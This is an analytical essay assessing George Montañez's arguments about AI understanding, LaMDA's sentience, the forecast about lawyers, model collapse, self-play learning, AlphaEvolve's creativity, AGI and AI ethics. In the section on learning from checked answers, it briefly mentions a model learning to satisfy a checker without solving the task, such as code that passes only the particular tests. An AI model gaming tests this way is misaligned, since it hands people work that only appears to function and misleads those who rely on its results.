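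Some of the best evidence for that claim comes from *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured how strongly seven models preferred "walk" to "drive" as the distance to the car wash varied from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Someone who understood that the car must be at the car wash would choose to drive at every distance. Instead, all seven models' preference for walking fell with distance, much as it did when the destination was a coffee shop. The car wash only shifted the whole curve towards driving. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at every distance, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

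This is close to what Montañez describes, where the same process produces both right and wrong answers. However, the models had to choose immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and Li and colleagues didn't run the same test on people. People might also be swayed by distance when making a snap decision.

Another of their experiments is less favourable to Montañez. It used 100 pairs of everyday questions, with a small difference within each pair that reverses the right answer. For example, driving to a car wash is right if you want the car washed, but walking is fine if you only want to buy a gift card. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the human raters, chose the option that the hidden requirement calls for. A perfect score is 100% in the first column and 0% in the second.

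| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed, which favours people in the comparison, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still told the two versions apart slightly better than the raters did. The models did worst when some object had to be at the destination. They got 73% of those questions right when the requirement applied, compared with 92–100% for other kinds. "No understanding whatsoever" describes these results poorly, although the car-wash weakness is real.

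In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, rejected the premise in 54.8% of cases. This rate is a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed. Models sometimes noticed the problem and went along anyway, as GLM-5.1 did on 44% of the requests.

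Wu and colleagues then took such cases from four models and asked each model about the underlying fact without the distracting task. Every model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. They conclude that the models have the common sense but fail to use it. This is too broad, because they retested only answers in which the model had already mentioned the problem. A model that never mentioned it might have lacked the knowledge.

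The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a single model performs. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the car-wash test 100 times out of 100 with one short set of instructions. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt, it passed at most 6 times out of 20. Sonnet understood the problem if understanding means having the relevant fact available, but not if it means applying that fact reliably. Montañez would say that a better prompt changes the statistics without changing the mechanism.

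He also makes a more philosophical argument that statistical systems don't reason, based on C. S. Lewis's distinction between causes and logical grounds. A person who knows that P is true and that P implies Q can conclude Q because it follows, but a language model's output is merely the effect of its inputs and training.

But a process can be both physically caused and logically valid. A simple program that derives Q from P and "P implies Q" runs entirely on physical causes, and every step is valid. Brains also work through physical causes, as far as neuroscientists can tell. If such causes rule out reasoning, they rule it out for people too, unless human thought is partly non-physical, which Montañez doesn't argue in the article. His position is also hard to reconcile with "Detecting Intelligence", where he defended inferring design by pointing out that a known mechanism doesn't rule out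 intelligence.

### From understanding to sentience

Even if LaMDA understood nothing, it might still have felt something. Newborn babies feel pain although they don't understand a word. Marks explicitly linked feeling to understanding, telling Lemoine that "sentience requires understanding" and that AI has none. Lemoine replied that LaMDA did understand what it was saying, so they never examined whether one requires the other.

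Concluding from a failed question that a chatbot isn't sentient requires a theory of what makes anything conscious, and the main theories disagree. In global workspace theory, consciousness depends on an architecture in which specialised processes broadcast information to the whole system. In integrated information theory, it depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, however well its programs talk. Others think that consciousness needs a living body. LaMDA's remark about lightning provides almost no evidence about whether it meets any of these criteria. Lemoine's claim that LaMDA linked Google's search, video and mapping systems behind a language model would, if true, be more relevant to global workspace theory.

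Lemoine made an argument, which he attributed to Turing, that doesn't require choosing a theory of consciousness. If nobody can reliably tell a program from a person, we must either accept that the program is conscious or admit that we don't know whether other people are. But we have evidence about other people besides conversation. They have the same kind of brain and body as we do, and they learned to talk about feelings without first training on billions of sentences by others who had them.

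A defender of Montañez can also settle for the weaker conclusion that what LaMDA said about itself is nearly worthless as evidence that it had feelings. This wouldn't prove that it had none, but the case for its sentience rested largely on those statements, and some were plainly unreliable. LaMDA said that it enjoyed time with friends and family and that it meditated every day. When Marks asked about the family, Lemoine said LaMDA regarded its developers as friends and family, with an earlier chatbot as its mother and a game-playing program as its father. An answer like that shows how easily a fluent system can produce a story to cover a gap.

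### The forecast about lawyers

Suleyman's deadline hasn't passed. Angelo (2026) reported the forecast in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* on 13 February 2026, so the deadline falls between February and August 2027.

Evidence from the courts mostly concerns errors. Smith cites a website that had collected nearly 1,000 cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The Law Gazette describes a case involving the firm Pinsent Masons. When a judge queried a citation, a junior associate replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The article blames poor supervision. Robbie (2026), in *‘Autocomplete on steroids’*, found that many lawyers insist no machine can do the core of their work, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

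None of this measures how well AI does legal work. A list of errors leaves out the correct answers and doesn't show how often lawyers make comparable mistakes without AI. A fair test would give lawyers and AI systems the same tasks and have experts grade the results without knowing which came from AI.

Montañez argues that a good trial lawyer watches how jurors react and adapts, as he does with his students, and he bets that AI will need "slightly more than 18 months" to learn this. He may well be right, but Suleyman's forecast covered only work done "sitting down at a computer", which doesn't include reading a jury.

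## Can AI do without human input, and does Montañez think it could become general or dangerous?

At COSM on 1 November 2023, Montañez argued that a language model trained only on its own output would soon deteriorate, so people must be supplying something it lacks.

He shared the panel with Marks and Dembski. According to Mind Matters News, Marks covered the history of AI and the Chinese room, Dembski discussed digital immortality and the limits of computing power, and Montañez explained how generative models encode relations between text and images. In the usual method, one neural network turns a caption into a long list of numbers and another does the same for a picture. Training adjusts both networks until each picture's numbers are close to those of its own caption. An image generator can then start from random noise and remove it step by step, steering towards a picture that fits the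 caption. The system learns these relations from training data in which people took most of the pictures and wrote most of the captions.

Mind Matters' *COSM 2023 Now on YouTube!* quotes Montañez's core argument that if ChatGPT were shut in a room and trained on its own outputs, "it would very quickly devolve", so what it does is "different from what we are bringing to the table as humans". He called such systems "vastly impressive" but "not quite there yet in terms of rationality or consciousness", and asked, "Will it ever get there?"

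Caitlin Cory of the Discovery Institute, who wrote the article, presents this as Montañez's view that AI "may never" surpass the human mind. That is compatible with what he said, since he left the question open, but "not quite there yet" suggests he hasn't ruled it out. Cory also writes about capabilities, while Montañez was talking about rationality and consciousness. These are different, because a machine could outdo people at most tasks without being conscious.

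### How models collapse

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Models lose quality and variety when each generation is trained on the output of earlier ones. In the simplest example, a researcher takes 100 measurements from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and fits a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. The researcher then draws 100 new values from the fitted curve, discards the old ones, fits again, and repeats.

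The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve tends to be too narrow. With n values, the expected variance is (n − 1)/n times the variance of the curve they came from, or 99% for n = 100. After k rounds:

expected variance = 0.99^k × original variance

This is about 37% of the original after 100 rounds and under 1% after 500. The median is lower, at about 13% after 100 rounds, because a few runs with high values raise the average. The model's mean also drifts, since nothing corrects it. Eventually the model produces almost the same value every time, with a root-mean-square error of about one original standard deviation.

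Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a word occurs once in a million words of text, and a model that has learned every word's frequency perfectly writes a million words. There is a 37% chance that the rare word won't appear, in which case a new model trained only on that output can't recover it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports this kind of loss in simple models trained for 12 generations, starting from *Moby-Dick* and *On the Origin of Species*. The paper likens it to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of how human populations can lose skills through imperfect copying.

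In 2023, researchers in Canada and the UK warned that chatbot output could drown out the human writing that chatbots learn from (Bresge, 2023, *Training AI on machine-generated text could lead to ‘model collapse,’ researchers warn*). Mind Matters' *Model Collapse* (2023), published in the same month as the COSM panel, covered one of their examples. The researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on generated text, and the tenth model responded to a prompt about English architecture with nonsense about jackrabbits. Shumailov and colleagues published the research in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They also found that performance fell only slightly when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

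### Keeping the original data

Most early studies assumed that each generation's output replaces the earlier training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the earlier data are kept. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier data, errors on test stories grew with each generation, and an eighth-generation model wrote about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When they added each model's stories to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell.

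They also studied the effect mathematically in a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The table shows how the model's error grows under three ways of handling the data, with the first generation's error set to 1.

| Generation | New data replace old data | New data replace old data, but the dataset grows each time | New data join old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
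| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, generation i's batch is one part in i of the total, so its random errors have a weight of 1/i and add 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The middle column shows that a larger dataset slows the decline but doesn't stop it if the original data are gone.

Keeping the data doesn't always work this well. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image model, trained on faces, still got slowly worse and stopped producing details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that sufficiently well-behaved models avoid collapse when data accumulate, but that others can still collapse severely.

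*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the data shrinks to nothing. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. The paper compares training on a mixed dataset with training on an equally large set of real data, and counts a lasting shortfall in performance as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only errors that keep growing. *Position* (2025) points out that when data accumulate, the real share falls towards zero, yet the error stays bounded. Synthetic data can therefore make a model worse than it would otherwise have been without making its errors grow indefinitely.

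### Does the missing ingredient have to be human?

Montañez was right about the room he described, where ChatGPT gets no original data. He later built a lecture around the argument and gave it at Baylor in November 2025 and at Cambridge in February 2026. In the abstract for *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information* (Montañez, 2025), he asks whether language models are "perpetual information machines" that produce endless correct text from finite training data. He answers that theory and experiments count against seeing them as "rational, information-generating entities".

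The data processing inequality, which Montañez used in "Detecting Intelligence", supports part of this. A model that learns only from an earlier model's output can't contain more information about the outside world than the earlier model did. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) uses the inequality to argue that self-improvement requires "grounding", meaning correction from something beyond the model's own output.

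But the inequality also applies to a person who never sees or hears anything new. People constantly get information from the world, so a fair comparison would give the machine a camera or let it run experiments. The grounding doesn't have to come from people either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a model on the shapes of drug molecules, and it got worse when its own output replaced the data, losing information about chemistry. The "original" children's stories in their language experiments came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and keeping them still prevented collapse, although those models had learned from human writing.

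Stephen Meyer, a philosopher of science at the Discovery Institute, draws a much larger conclusion from model collapse. In Into the Impossible's *Intelligent Design Theorist*, he says that a model's output becomes incoherent without text from conscious agents. He takes this as support for his view that meaningful information always comes from a mind, which he applies to living things. But a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own output collapses in the same way even if the original data are measurements of rainfall, which does not come from a mind. Collapse shows that a copy depends on its source, but does not show whether the source has a mind. There is no good evidence that Montañez makes Meyer's argument.

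The inequality is even less of an obstacle in mathematics. A five-line program can print correct sums forever. The sums contain no new information in the technical sense, because the program already determines them. Neither does a proof of a famous conjecture, because it follows from the axioms. So even if Montañez is right that language models don't generate information, they could still produce any number of truths that nobody knew.

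### Learning from checked answers

A model can even improve by training on its own output if something separates good output from bad. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games. It started with random play. Before each move it searched ahead, guided by a neural network's estimates of which moves were promising and who would win. The search usually found better moves than the network alone. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the search's moves and the game's winner, which the rules of Go determine. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

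This was self-play, in which a system generates its training data by playing against itself. People supplied the rules, the learning method and the computers, but no examples of good play.

Developers do something similar with language models when a program can check the answers. If a model solves a kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, fifty attempts would produce about five correct answers. Training on those five makes correct answers more likely, while training on all fifty would mostly teach the model its own mistakes. Each check adds at most one bit of information, and about 0.47 bits on average at a 10% success rate, so the loop is no longer closed. This fits the second theorem in Montañez's own "The Famine of Forte", which ties a search's success to the information it gets about the target.

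Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way from proofs checked by Lean, a program that verifies every step. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated them into Lean's formal language.

This approach has limits. If every attempt fails, the model has no successes to learn from. A model may also learn to satisfy the checker without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that passes the particular tests and does nothing else useful, which is another example of Goodhart's law. No program can reliably check a legal strategy or an essay, so people often do the selecting in those cases. In Communications of the ACM's *The Collapse of GPT*, the computer scientist Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the *Nature* study, notes that people don't post everything their chatbots write, so some of the worst output never reaches the internet.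 The same article describes experiments in which a language model rates its own output, which is a weaker safeguard because the model may be unable to detect its own errors.

### What new algorithms say about creativity

Checking also lets AI systems find things that aren't in their training data. An early example is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Language models propose changes to a computer program, a second program scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

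People chose the problem for AlphaEvolve, wrote the scoring program and provided a starting point, and its language models had learned from human writing, but nobody gave it the answer.

Marks and Dembski both treat creativity as something that sets people apart from machines. AlphaEvolve was creative if creativity means producing something new and valuable that the makers didn't foresee. But if it means deciding which questions are worth asking, this result isn't evidence of creativity, because people made that decision. Learning from human work doesn't disqualify the system, since Strassen learned from other mathematicians too. Model collapse doesn't count against it either, because collapse comes from training on unselected output, and AlphaEvolve's scoring program rejected most of what the models proposed.

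### Could AI become general?

Montañez has given no known date or probability for AGI, which he treated as a worthwhile goal in the 2019 interview. In the Mind Matters article "Of Logic and Lawyers", he declines to set hard limits on AI and says he has never been comfortable doing so. He also doubts that developers have exhausted what they can get from "web-scale, surface-level, syntactic encoding of meaning".

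Montañez's scepticism is about how the systems work. "Capability isn't comprehension", he writes. Because AGI is a matter of capability, he could accept that a machine had reached it and still deny that the machine understood anything.

He is less clear about whether a future machine could reason. He writes that language models can't do so "given their current feed-forward, cause-and-effect mechanism", and the word "current" seems to leave room for a better design. But he also calls the gap between cause-and-effect and logical grounds "vast and unbridgeable". Every computer works by cause and effect. If the gap is unbridgeable, no computer will ever reason, so the answer to his question in 2023 is no, at least for rationality, and he can't also treat the question as open.

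### The dangers he does discuss

Montañez's fullest statement on risk is the Mind Matters News text of his 2018 ethics talk at Baylor. He said he was "not worried about the future of AI" but was concerned about the systems already in use. He named weapons, terrorism and fraud as obvious threats, and also discussed unintended harms such as greater inequality, invasions of privacy and negligence. One of his examples was the self-driving Uber car that had killed a pedestrian in Arizona that March.

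He organised his advice around a verse from the Book of Micah about acting justly, loving mercy and walking humbly. Under justice, he criticised models that predict whether a prisoner will reoffend. Some models use early contact with the police, although police patrol poor minority neighbourhoods more heavily and prosecute young people there more often for the same offences. Some also count whether a person's neighbours have been in trouble, which punishes people for what others did. Where justice is at stake, he prefers models that people can inspect, such as decision trees, because people can't show that a decision against them was wrong without knowing the reasons for it.

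He also warned that predicting rare events produces many false alarms. Suppose that 99% of terrorists practise a certain religion, that 1% of the population does, and that one person in 100,000 is a terrorist. The chance that a follower of the religion is a terrorist is 0.99 × 0.00001 / 0.01, or just under 0.1%. If people were punished for following that religion, about 999 of every 1,000 people punished would not be terrorists.

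For Montañez, mercy means not taking an advantage one could take. Some insurers use models to predict which customers won't shop around, then charge those customers more. He suspects that many of them are poor or recent immigrants. He says developers should leave out information that invades privacy or stands in for race, and accept losing "a few points of model accuracy" as a result.

This is easiest to accept when the developer or its client bears the loss, as the insurer would, but in other cases somebody else does. A less accurate medical model may miss more sick patients, and a less accurate model of reoffending may keep harmless people in prison or release dangerous ones. Montañez doesn't say how to weigh these harms. He also says he won't try to settle whose ethics a system should follow, and assumes for the talk that people have agreed on one framework.

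His comments on human extinction are much briefer. In the talk, he called it premature to worry that superhuman AI might make people redundant or "possibly eliminate us entirely". He has made no other known argument on the subject. The Daily Wire's *A Conversation on AI We Need To Have*, the page for a February 2026 interview with Montañez and Meyer, includes the question "are we screwed?" but not his answer.

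His reasons in 2018 were about consciousness, which nobody had a clear path to building into machines. But a machine doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, and in the same talk Montañez said current systems are "not sentient, but they are still dangerous". How much harm a system could do depends on its capabilities, its goals and what people let it control. Montañez declines to set limits on capabilities, so his doubts about machine consciousness give little reassurance about extinction.
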